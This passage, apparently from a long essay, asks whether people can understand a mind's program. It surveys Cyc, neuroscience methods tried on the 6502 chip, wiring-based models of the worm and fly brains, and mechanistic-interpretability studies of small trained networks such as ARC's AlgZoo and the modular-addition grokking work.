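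Correcting an assertion safely is harder. If Cyc wrongly concluded that an estranged father was delighted by his daughter's graduation, deleting the assertion that parents love their children would remove the mistake, but also a great many correct conclusions. An engineer would do better to add an exception for estranged parents, and later perhaps another for parents who do not know that they have a child. This begins to resemble the patching that Weizenbaum described. But in Cyc each exception is a readable statement and each past conclusion comes with its reasons, so an engineer can check which old answers a change would affect, though it is harder to predict the effect on questions nobody has asked yet.

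Outsiders found gaps in Cyc's knowledge and problems with its organisation. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the project in 1994 with a long list of everyday questions and found that Cyc lacked a good deal of elementary knowledge. The contexts meant to divide Cyc into manageable pieces, called microtheories, also became hard to manage. In 2010, Jordi Conesa and colleagues studied ResearchCyc, a version for researchers, and found over 20,000 microtheories in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep, with many redundant links and some microtheories that were almost empty.

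These researchers were in a similar position to the second group in Naur's story. They had the assertions, but not the years of conversation in which Cyc's builders had decided how to categorize the world, so their difficulties are poor evidence about how well the builders understood Cyc. The builders' confidence is not very good evidence either, because few outsiders could check it. Ernest Davis and Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and what it could do.

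### Failure and understanding

Cyc never reached human-level common sense, and people often treat it as a warning against writing intelligence by hand. But a program can be very incomplete and still perfectly comprehensible, as ELIZA was, so Cyc's failure doesn't show that people couldn't understand it. If Cyc can't infer whether people get wet in the rain because nobody has entered anything about rain, the failure is easy to explain and fairly easy to correct.

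The readability of Cyc's assertions also does not show that people could understand a mind's program written in the same way, because much of what Cyc lacked might have been harder to understand than what it had. Its builders could most easily write down what people can put into words. A complete mind's program would also need whatever allows people to recognise a face or judge which of a thousand facts matters at the moment. Some of that may be knowledge of the sort Naur thought nobody could express in rules.

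Cyc shows that people can explain individual conclusions drawn from a very large body of hand-written knowledge. This counts against the simple argument that a program can't be understood because of its size, since Cyc ended up with more assertions than Cherniak's inventory had items, though his items were much longer. It is weaker evidence that people can predict Cyc's conclusions. Someone explaining an answer already has it and only needs to cover the assertions that produced it, while someone predicting it also has to rule out everything else in Cyc that might change it.

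AI systems can now write code much faster than people can read it, so even a program made of readable instructions may never have had a human author who understood it. If Naur was right, people reviewing it start where his second group did, with the text and perhaps some documents, but they have no first group to ask.

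## Copied circuits: a microprocessor, a worm and a fly

Cyc's builders could enter only what people can put into words. Copying a circuit avoids this limit, because a good copy contains whatever the original contains, even if nobody can describe it. Engineers and biologists have mapped a few circuits completely enough to show how much people can learn from a wiring diagram.

### Neuroscience on a chip

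In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understood. The chip, the MOS 6502, was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical one ran the Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had photographed the silicon and worked out the connections between its 3,510 main transistors, which act as switches. The team's simulation follows every transistor and wire accurately enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They studied only the first ten seconds of each because the simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games properly.

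Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to a unit that adds them. That unit is made of adders for single binary digits, each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to an account like this.

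They first disabled the transistors one at a time, by holding each one permanently on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, any of a further 200 stopped two, and any of 186 stopped just one. A transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong does something much more general, such as part of an addition, which only that game happened to need as it started. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might conclude that the part was specific to one behavior. With three other games, the list of transistors that stopped just one would probably be different.

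Neuroscientists also draw *tuning curves*, which show how a neuron's activity varies with some feature of the world, such as the angle of a line that an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched on, and plotted the rate of spikes against the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. Yet none of the five whose curves they published had any direct role in setting the brightness. Their activity probably varied with the stage of the game, as the brightness of the picture did.

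*Dimensionality reduction* describes the activity of many parts as combinations of a few underlying patterns. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, then compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. The method did find real and important signals, but the clock times every operation on the chip, so finding it does not help anyone work out how the chip adds.

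Even the complete wiring diagram was little help by itself. A program that grouped the transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Some of the groups corresponded to real functions, such as storing a digit, but nobody could have used them to reconstruct how the processor works.

### Invention and analysis

Humans can understand the chip. A small team designed it in a few years, and engineers can explain its behaviour from its parts and predict what it will do with a new program. Jonas and Kording therefore blame the methods. They think a better theory would have helped most, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. They also wanted experiments that isolate a single operation. If the chip had done the same sum over and over, disabling transistors would have shown which ones do sums.

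Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains than on the processor. They acknowledge that neurons are noisier than transistors and have far more inputs, but they point out that most of the differences make the chip easier to study. The chip has only a few thousand parts, all of one kind, and it does exactly the same thing every time.

Still, damage to a brain might reveal more about a particular behaviour than damage to the chip reveals about a game. A games console stores Donkey Kong in a cartridge, and its processor runs whatever program it is given. In a brain, as far as anyone knows, much of what an animal has learned lies in the strengths of the same connections that do the processing. Jonas and Kording also say that they tested a naive use of each method, and ten seconds of a game starting up is a narrow sample of what a processor can do. Their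 results are a good reason to distrust methods tried only on brains, where nobody can check the answer, but they are much weaker evidence about what a careful neuroscientist could find.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had already explained in *Vehicles* (1984) why designers have an easier task. He imagined small carts with light sensors that drive their wheels. If each of two sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side, the cart turns towards a lamp and speeds up as it gets closer, as if attacking. Anyone who builds this cart can see why it charges, but someone who only watches it will probably imagine a more complicated mechanism. Braitenberg called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. People who copy an evolved circuit are better off than the observer because they can see the wiring, but they don't know what each part is for, as an inventor would, and there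 is no designer to ask.

### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose clusters of neurons Cherniak studied, is about a millimetre long. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published the wiring in 1986 after about fifteen years of work. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was inadequate, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed electron microscope photographs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, list about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical connections between neurons and 2,000 connections to muscles. At one connection a second, a person could read them all in a little over two hours, compared with nearly 32 years for the mind's program as Cherniak describes it.

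The wiring has helped to explain several simple behaviours. A worm backs away when touched near the head and moves forwards when touched on the tail. Martin Chalfie and colleagues worked out the circuit in 1985, partly by killing individual cells with a laser. Touch sensors in the front half of the worm excite the neurons that drive it backwards and inhibit those that drive it forwards, while sensors in the rear half do the opposite. This account explains the behaviour from the parts, and we can predict from it that a worm without its front sensors should ignore a touch near the head but still respond to one on the tail.

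Since 2005 biologists have also been able to control the worm's neurons with light, a technique called *optogenetics*. They have used it to identify neurons that control the rhythm of crawling, others that combine several smells into a signal of how attractive the smells are, and others that switch the worm's behaviour when the oxygen level changes.

Nobody has explained the whole worm in this way, or simulated all its behaviour. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl, but its neurons send signals to its body and receive none back. In BAAIWorm, which appeared in 2024, signals run both ways, and the worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. It models 136 neurons in detail, along with 96 muscles, but its makers could check only five of the neuron models against electrical recordings. They adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity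 resembled that of real worms. Zanichelli and colleagues point out, about a simulation of rat cortex, that very different settings can produce similar activity. The resemblance is therefore limited evidence that BAAIWorm works as the worm does.

Such adjustments are necessary because a map of the synapses shows where they are, but not how strongly or quickly each one acts. It also omits signals that travel outside the synapses. Neurons release small molecules called *neuropeptides*, which can drift to cells that have no synapse with the sender. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors, but no simulation includes them. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues published measurements of how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons. They activated neurons with light and recorded the responses of others. The signals often did not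 follow the routes that the wiring suggested, because of signalling outside the synapses.

Some of the missing detail may not matter. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections, yet worms behave in much the same way. This is some evidence that their behaviour can be described more briefly than by listing all of a worm's connections, though nobody has found such a description.

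People can also predict some of the worm's neural activity without using its wiring. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The forecasts did not account for what the worms were sensing. The researchers estimated that extending the forecasts from 20 time steps to 180 would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. A larger network of this kind might predict very well without helping biologists explain why one neuron affects another.

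The worm is poor evidence that people can't understand a copied circuit, because no one has a complete copy to study. But its nervous system has few parts and is still hard to explain, so size is not the only difficulty.

### The fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Computers did most of the tracing, and people spent about 33 working years correcting it. In 2025 another group released a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

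Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the female's wiring into a working model of 127,400 neurons. All the neurons follow the same rule:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, g is the input from other neurons and T is 20 milliseconds. Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting level. When another neuron fires, it raises or lowers g in proportion to the number of synapses between the two, which is listed in a table of connections with millions of entries. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest. Shiu and colleagues used existing automated predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. They took the other values from earlier studies and adjusted only one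 number, the strength of each synapse, which is the same throughout the brain.

They tested the model mainly on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. MN9 fired every time they strongly activated the model's sugar sensors. They had set the synapse strength so that MN9 would respond well to sugar, so this was not much of a prediction. But when they shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 versions, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

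Shiu and colleagues then activated neurons in the model one at a time, and silenced them one at a time while the sugar sensors were active. This narrowed the search from the whole brain to 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can make MN9 fire. Fourteen of them also seemed to be needed for MN9's normal response.

To test the model on living flies, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved.

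| Model's prediction | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| It will extend | 10 | 1 |
| It will not extend | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But extension was rare, so predicting that it would never happen would have been right about 87 percent of the time. It's more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 types that cause extension, with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91 percent agreed with the experiments. Excluding this screen, the figure is 84 percent.

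Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracts flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons reduced MN9's activity, but not enough to cancel a strong response to sugar. As predicted, when the researchers activated Ir94e neurons with light in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar water but still extended it to strong sugar water.

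One set of touch sensors in the antenna connects directly, through 78 synapses, to a neuron that triggers grooming, but activating the sensors in a living fly barely affects that neuron. Shiu and colleagues also used the model to find a possible explanation for this, one that would be hard to get from a list of connections. In the model, the sensors also excite three other neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron. When the researchers silenced those three in the model, the sensors could activate the grooming neuron. They had not yet tried this in a living fly.

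The model's failures also have fairly clear causes. It did not predict that activating a type of neuron called Phantom would extend the fly's proboscis. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so activating it may free the next neuron in the path from inhibition. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there was no inhibition for Phantom to remove. Another type, Usnea, seems to work through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

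Copying the wiring has produced real explanations, at least for short paths from a sense to a muscle. For both feeding and grooming, biologists already knew which neurons detect the stimulus and which trigger the movement, and they knew something about the neurons in between. Flies also court, fight and form memories, and these behaviours depend on much that the model omits, such as hunger and other internal states. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, rated simulations of several animals' brains on ten scales, including how much learning they allow, and found none that did well on all of them.

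Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model of part of the fly's visual system from partial wiring maps. To find the strengths of its connections, they trained the model to detect movement in film clips. The trained model reproduced known properties of the fly's motion-detecting neurons, such as their preferences for particular directions.

Researchers have also simulated the fly's body. The NeuroMechFly team built theirs from X-ray scans of a real fly and gave it vision and smell in 2024. When it had to follow another fly, they used Lappalainen's model to process what it saw. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a fly with 67 body segments that walks and flies realistically, including rapid turns in the air. However, the artificial network that controls this fly does not copy a fly's brain, and it learned partly by imitating the movements of real flies.

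Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that someone has copied a brain. People watching a film of a simulated fly walking to its food cannot tell whether the fly's wiring or a trained controller is producing the steps. A better test would be to silence the same neuron in the simulated fly and in living flies, and see whether both lose the same behaviour.

### Copying a human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece mapped in enough detail to show its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but the published map included only 104 that people had fully checked, at more than three and a half hours each. At that rate, checking a whole brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100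 in recent work on young zebrafish, but the images of one human brain would still fill at least two billion terabytes.

Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains. Lu and colleagues have run a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, but they had no map of a human brain's synapses to copy. The New Atlantis objected that the makers of an earlier simulation, which the press had compared to a cat's brain, could have made it "human-scale" by simplifying each neuron and using the spare computing power to add more.

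Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well. But if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer, while an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation requires. As The New Atlantis observed, small errors in the model neurons might cancel out like noise, or they might build up until the whole system behaved quite differently.

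Even if engineers succeeded in simulating a mind, they might understand the scanner and the simulation software perfectly without being able to explain a single thought, which would put them in the same position as Bonini with his simulated firm.

But the makers of an emulation could run experiments on it that are impossible on a living brain. They could stop it, restore a saved state, change one connection and ask the same question again, as researchers already do with artificial neural networks. Biologists can silence a neuron in a fly, but they can't return the fly to exactly the same state and repeat the same second with a different neuron silenced, and a person who answers the same question twice may remember the first time.

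They could also keep simplifying the copy until its behaviour changed. If it still behaved like a person after they replaced its detailed neurons with much simpler ones, they would have a shorter description of the mind. Shiu's model is a modest success of this kind, since it leaves out the shapes of the neurons and most of their chemistry, but most of its tested predictions were still correct.

This kind of access is not enough by itself, because Jonas and Kording could alter their chip however they liked and still got misleading results. Shiu and colleagues had a much less accurate copy but learned more from it, probably because they chose behaviours with a known start and finish that use a small part of the brain. The same approach might explain how a human emulation blinks or recognises a letter. It is harder to see how it would explain why someone turned down a job, since that decision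 could involve memories and feelings from all over the brain. Silencing every pair of neurons would take about 3.7 × 10^21 runs, so the investigators would need a theory to help them choose experiments. They might also have to limit those experiments, because an accurate emulation of a person might be able to suffer.

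## Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Anyone with a trained neural network has a complete copy to study, which biologists still lack for the worm. A tiny network should give people their best chance of understanding the whole thing. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put a lot of work into one with 432 parameters, whose values would fit on a page or two, but could not fully explain it.

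### What counts as a full explanation

ARC intended the collection as a test for *mechanistic interpretability*, research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its parameters and internal activity. Researchers in this field disagree about whether to aim for complete explanations, and ARC thinks they are also confused about what a complete explanation would be. In ARC's view, explaining why a network does well means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its structure. ARC calls the result a *mechanistic estimate*. If a network has to choose one of ten positions, a very crude mechanistic estimate is that it is right 10 percent of the time, which someone could work out without looking inside it.

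ARC judges these estimates in two ways. One is to compare them with random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and counts its correct answers. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million. The resulting accuracy estimate is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses as many multiplications has to be at least as accurate. Because a method could get one network right by luck, it has to match sampling on average over many versions of the network.

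The other way is *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits how much of a network's success is still a coincidence once someone has explained it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that has eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, that is 256 bits of surprise, one for each combination. The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs. Noting this takes one bit and reduces the total to 1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 107 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the negation of the top half, so one of them is always true. Checking this gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise unexplained.

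ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network, a rough measure of how precisely training had to set the parameters. This differs from Kolmogorov complexity because random parameters have no short description, yet there is nothing surprising about them to explain.

### Ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and says which is the second-largest, that is, the smaller. It has two neurons, p and q. A neuron is "on" when its value is above zero, and any negative result becomes zero. ARC first rescaled the neurons, which simplifies the parameters without changing the network's answers. After the first number, the neurons are

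p = max(0, x₀)
q = max(0, −x₀)

After the second number, their new values are

p′ = max(0, x₁ − ap + bq)
q′ = max(0, −x₁ + cp − dq)

The network then gives each position a score and chooses the higher one:

score for the first number = ep′ − fq′
score for the second number = −gp′ + hq′

The letters a to h stand for eight positive parameters. The other two parameters are the +1 and −1 that multiply the inputs. Training made a and d at most 1, and b and c at least 1.

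The method is easiest to follow when all eight letters equal 1. Since p − q is always x₀, the new values are then p′ = max(0, x₁ − x₀) and q′ = max(0, x₀ − x₁). If the numbers are 3 and 5, p′ is 2 and q′ is 0. The first number therefore scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network correctly chooses the 3. ARC built this version by hand, and it is always right.

The trained network only approximates it. Let D be the second number's score minus the first's, so that D should be negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger. Each neuron is either on or off at each step, and while none of them switches, D follows a simple formula:

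D = Ax₀ − Bx₁

A and B are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are on. The inputs fall into six regions, each with its own A and B.

| First number | Second number | Neurons on at the end | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Well above the first | p | A < B |
| Positive | Near the first | Both | A ≈ B |
| Positive | Well below the first | q | A > B |
| Negative | Well above the first | p | A > B |
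| Negative | Near the first | Both | A ≈ B |
| Negative | Well below the first | q | A < B |

The network is always right in four of the regions. For example, if both numbers are positive, x₁ is larger than x₀ and B is larger than A, then Bx₁ must exceed Ax₀, so D is negative, as it should be. The network makes mistakes only in the two regions where the numbers are close together. There it switches its answer at Ax₀ = Bx₁ instead of at x₀ = x₁. A and B differ by about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

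ARC draws the test numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, so the point (x₀, x₁) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The error rate is therefore the share of the full circle taken up by the two thin wedges between the lines. The wedges add up to about 1/2¹¹ of a radian out of 2π, which gives one error in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as good an estimate.

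The surprise of this explanation is about 40 bits. ARC checked the signs of the ten parameters and whether each of a, b, c and d was above or below 1, which adds 14 bits. Comparing A with B in the four safe regions adds another 4. In each of the other two regions, finding that A and B agree to one part in 2¹¹ adds 11 bits, or 22 in total. The calculation is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains after that. ARC says only that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization, so even here its claim to full understanding depends on a rough judgment.

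### Why checking every region stops working

Checking every region is practical only for very small networks. Two neurons over two steps have four switches with 16 combined settings, only six of which occur. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, so it has 160 switches with up to 2¹⁶⁰ combined settings, or about 10⁴⁸. Many of those cannot occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

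Surprise accounting rules out such an explanation even if a computer could finish it. At 32 bits per parameter, the network has fewer than 14,000 bits of parameters, and training cannot have put in more optimization than that. An explanation that used one bit for each region would exceed this limit after 14,000 regions, and would end up as a list of coincidences much longer than the network.

The 32-parameter network correctly finds the second-largest of three numbers 98.5 percent of the time. It has four neurons and up to 4,096 settings of its switches, which ARC already considered too many for this method alone. But some parts of the network are nearly mirror images of others, so ARC could cover several regions with one check. ARC's estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling, but it is less sure that they amount to a full understanding. ARC also used what it learned to build a version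 by hand that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

### The network with 432 parameters

The 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. ARC explained five of its 16 neurons, starting with two that affect each other but receive almost nothing from the rest. When the network reads a number x, these two change roughly as follows:

new neuron 2 = max(0, neuron 2 + neuron 4)
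new neuron 4 = max(0, x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. Three more neurons build on these two. The table shows what all five would do with the numbers 2, 5, 3 and 1 if ARC's approximate description were exact.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
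|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest one. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. In the last row, neuron 1 leaves out the 5, so the largest remaining number is 3, and neuron 1 holds 3 minus 1, which is 2.

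One way to find the second-largest of ten numbers is to leave out each number in turn and take the largest of the rest. The result is the largest number every time except when that number is left out, and then it is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that calculates all ten results and is right 99 percent of the time. But this network needs 22 neurons and therefore 726 parameters. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in its own version.

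ARC knows a good method for the task but does not know how much the trained network uses it. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, which makes them hard to study separately. The descriptions of the first five neurons are also approximate, and their errors matter more as ARC moves to neurons that depend on those five. Unless it accounts for those errors, ARC cannot explain why the network is right 95.3 percent of the time instead of, say, 80 percent.

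An earlier challenge had a similar outcome. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, published two trained networks and asked people to find how each worked and what rule he had used to label its training examples. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* explains how one of them works, but argues that recovering the rule would be intractable because the network had not learned it. Knowing the task a network was trained on, or a good way to do that task, is therefore a poor substitute for examining the network.

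### Attempts to meet the challenge

ARC challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy at least as efficiently as sampling, and to test it on copies of the network with noise added to the parameters. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have met the challenge.

Two readers made progress soon after ARC posted it on the forum LessWrong. One fitted a simple formula to four neurons, using the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. He said this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

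The other, Martin Keane, found that the network is always right when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the other eight. Disabling almost any neuron badly reduced its accuracy. He also found that the network works differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first. Once he knew which neurons were on at each step, he could replace the rest of the calculation with a single linear one, but he needed a different one for each of the 90 pairs of positions. When someone asked whether he could use this to estimate the network's accuracy from its parameters instead of by observation, he said he was getting close. He later posted code for his analysis but was unsure whether it met ARC's requirements.

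ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with random parameters without running any inputs through them. They started with the distribution of the inputs and worked out approximately how each layer would change its average, its spread and some finer features of its shape. For networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, their best methods had squared errors roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation.

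Such a network has about 330,000 parameters, yet it is easier to estimate than ARC's trained network, which has 432. Random parameters tend to average out, while trained ones work together in ways that a method has to detect. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem, along with very deep networks and those with few neurons per layer. They expect a method for trained networks to need a record of the training as well as the final parameters.

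The challenge was less than a year old in October 2026, and ARC says researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks. The failure so far is therefore only weak evidence that no good explanation exists.

### Addition on a clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains a much larger network rather well. The network was a small *transformer*, the type used in language models, with about 227,000 parameters. The researchers trained it to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. It added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 makes 37.

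It turned out to use trigonometry. It represents each number as an angle, adds the angles for a and b, and then gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This score is highest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. With only one value of k, the right answer would score 1 and the next-best 0.998, which leaves little margin for error. The network combines five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The five waves reinforce one another at the right answer and mostly cancel out elsewhere.

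Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. Of the 512 neurons in its main layer, 433 closely followed formulas based on a single value of k. Replacing those neurons with the formulas increased the network's measure of error by only 3 percent and did not affect its accuracy. Removing any of the five waves from the output made the network much worse. Removing everything except those waves made it slightly better, so the parts that the explanation left out were mostly noise.

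During training, the network first memorised its examples, which were 30 percent of all possible sums. Only much later, after about 10,000 passes through the examples, did it abruptly become able to do the others. Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to measure the five waves during training, and found that the trigonometric method had been developing gradually for thousands of passes before the improvement appeared in the network's answers. However, they could not predict when the improvement would come.

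This network has over 500 times as many parameters as the one ARC failed to understand, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. One likely reason is that modular addition has a neat mathematical structure, which the network repeats with small variations across hundreds of neurons. The 432-parameter network has only 16 neurons for a messier task, and seems to need nearly all of them. ARC expects that networks of a few hundred parameters will have to become easy to understand before people can fully understand language models with billions. That may be right, but very small networks could also be unusually hard to understand for their size because they have too few neurons to use separate ones for different jobs.

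According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found seemingly different mechanisms in other networks trained on modular addition when they changed the training settings or the type of network. The paper proposes a single, more abstract algorithm that covers them all.

Whether researchers find a short description of a network can depend on the mathematical tools they use. Earlier researchers analysed networks trained on modular multiplication with the same tools as for addition, and found a dense mixture of waves that seemed hard to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was the wrong tool for multiplication. The nonzero remainders after division by a prime number can all be written as powers of one of them, and to multiply powers one adds the exponents. With remainders after division by 7,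 for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. In terms of these exponents, the multiplication network is also doing addition on a clock, so it has a short description that earlier researchers had good reason to think didn't exist.

### Understanding as a short proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured understanding by how short a proof of a network's accuracy could be. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92 percent accuracy. They attend more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copy whatever they attend to.

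Someone who knows nothing about a network's mechanism can still prove how accurate it is by checking all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. Knowing the mechanism makes shorter proofs possible. For example, Gross and colleagues showed that if a network correctly handles certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also correctly handle many other lists. Their shorter proofs guaranteed a lower accuracy than checking every input did.

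| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs listed | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The last proof is another 16 times shorter, but it guarantees 25 points less, even though the networks' actual accuracy is unchanged.

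The guarantees fall because the explanation doesn't cover small irregularities. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push the network towards the same mistake. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of four sets of parameters separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation people could follow for why such errors don't add up. If so, the compression premise would hold for proofs about many networks even when their main mechanism is simple.

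ARC, which funded this work, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It compares the problem to showing that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros. Nobody has proved this, but it is the sensible estimate unless someone finds a pattern in the digits. ARC similarly assumes that the irregularities in a network are unrelated, and revises its estimate if someone shows otherwise. For the same networks, ARC's estimates were much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the guarantees were.

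### Whether these standards ask too much

All of these measures are stricter than everyday standards of understanding. A mechanic can explain how an engine works and what will happen if a valve sticks, even if they can't deduce from the drawings how often that model of engine breaks down. Nanda and colleagues understood their network rather well by the definition used in the argument about minds, though they did not prove its accuracy.

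A strict standard does, however, guard against mistaking a partial explanation for a complete one. Someone who found the five tidy neurons in ARC's network might stop there, having explained how a network could find the second-largest number. Explaining this network's accuracy also requires accounting for the other 11 neurons, because they affect the answer too.

In another way, ARC's standard is too weak. An estimate of 95.3 percent does not show which lists the network will get wrong, and a computer could produce it through a calculation that no person can follow. The work on random networks is similar, since it predicts an average without explaining any particular output. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton of ARC, presents the aim of matching sampling as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. But ARC also says "interpretability" may not be the best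 word for its approach.

Under surprise accounting, if a network has memorised unrelated facts and no explanation has a lower total surprise than a list of them, ARC also accepts the list as a good enough explanation. By this standard, people could fully explain Cherniak's two million memories by listing them, if the memories really are unrelated.

Both of ARC's measures also depend on knowing the network's task and what inputs it will get. For finding the second-largest of ten random numbers, both can be stated in a line or two. Nobody has a comparable specification for a mind's program. Even with samples of human experience, researchers would need a way to make such estimates when the inputs come from data instead of a known formula, a problem Wu and colleagues leave open.

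## Large language models

Describing what a large language model was trained to do is easy, but does little to explain how it works. Given a text, the model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It then adds that token to the text and predicts another. After training on enormous amounts of writing, such models can also translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems. They cover much more of human cognition than Cyc did, though not all of it, and nobody wrote their contents by hand.

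Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed attempts to explain them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for working out how a model arrives at a particular token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies that method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

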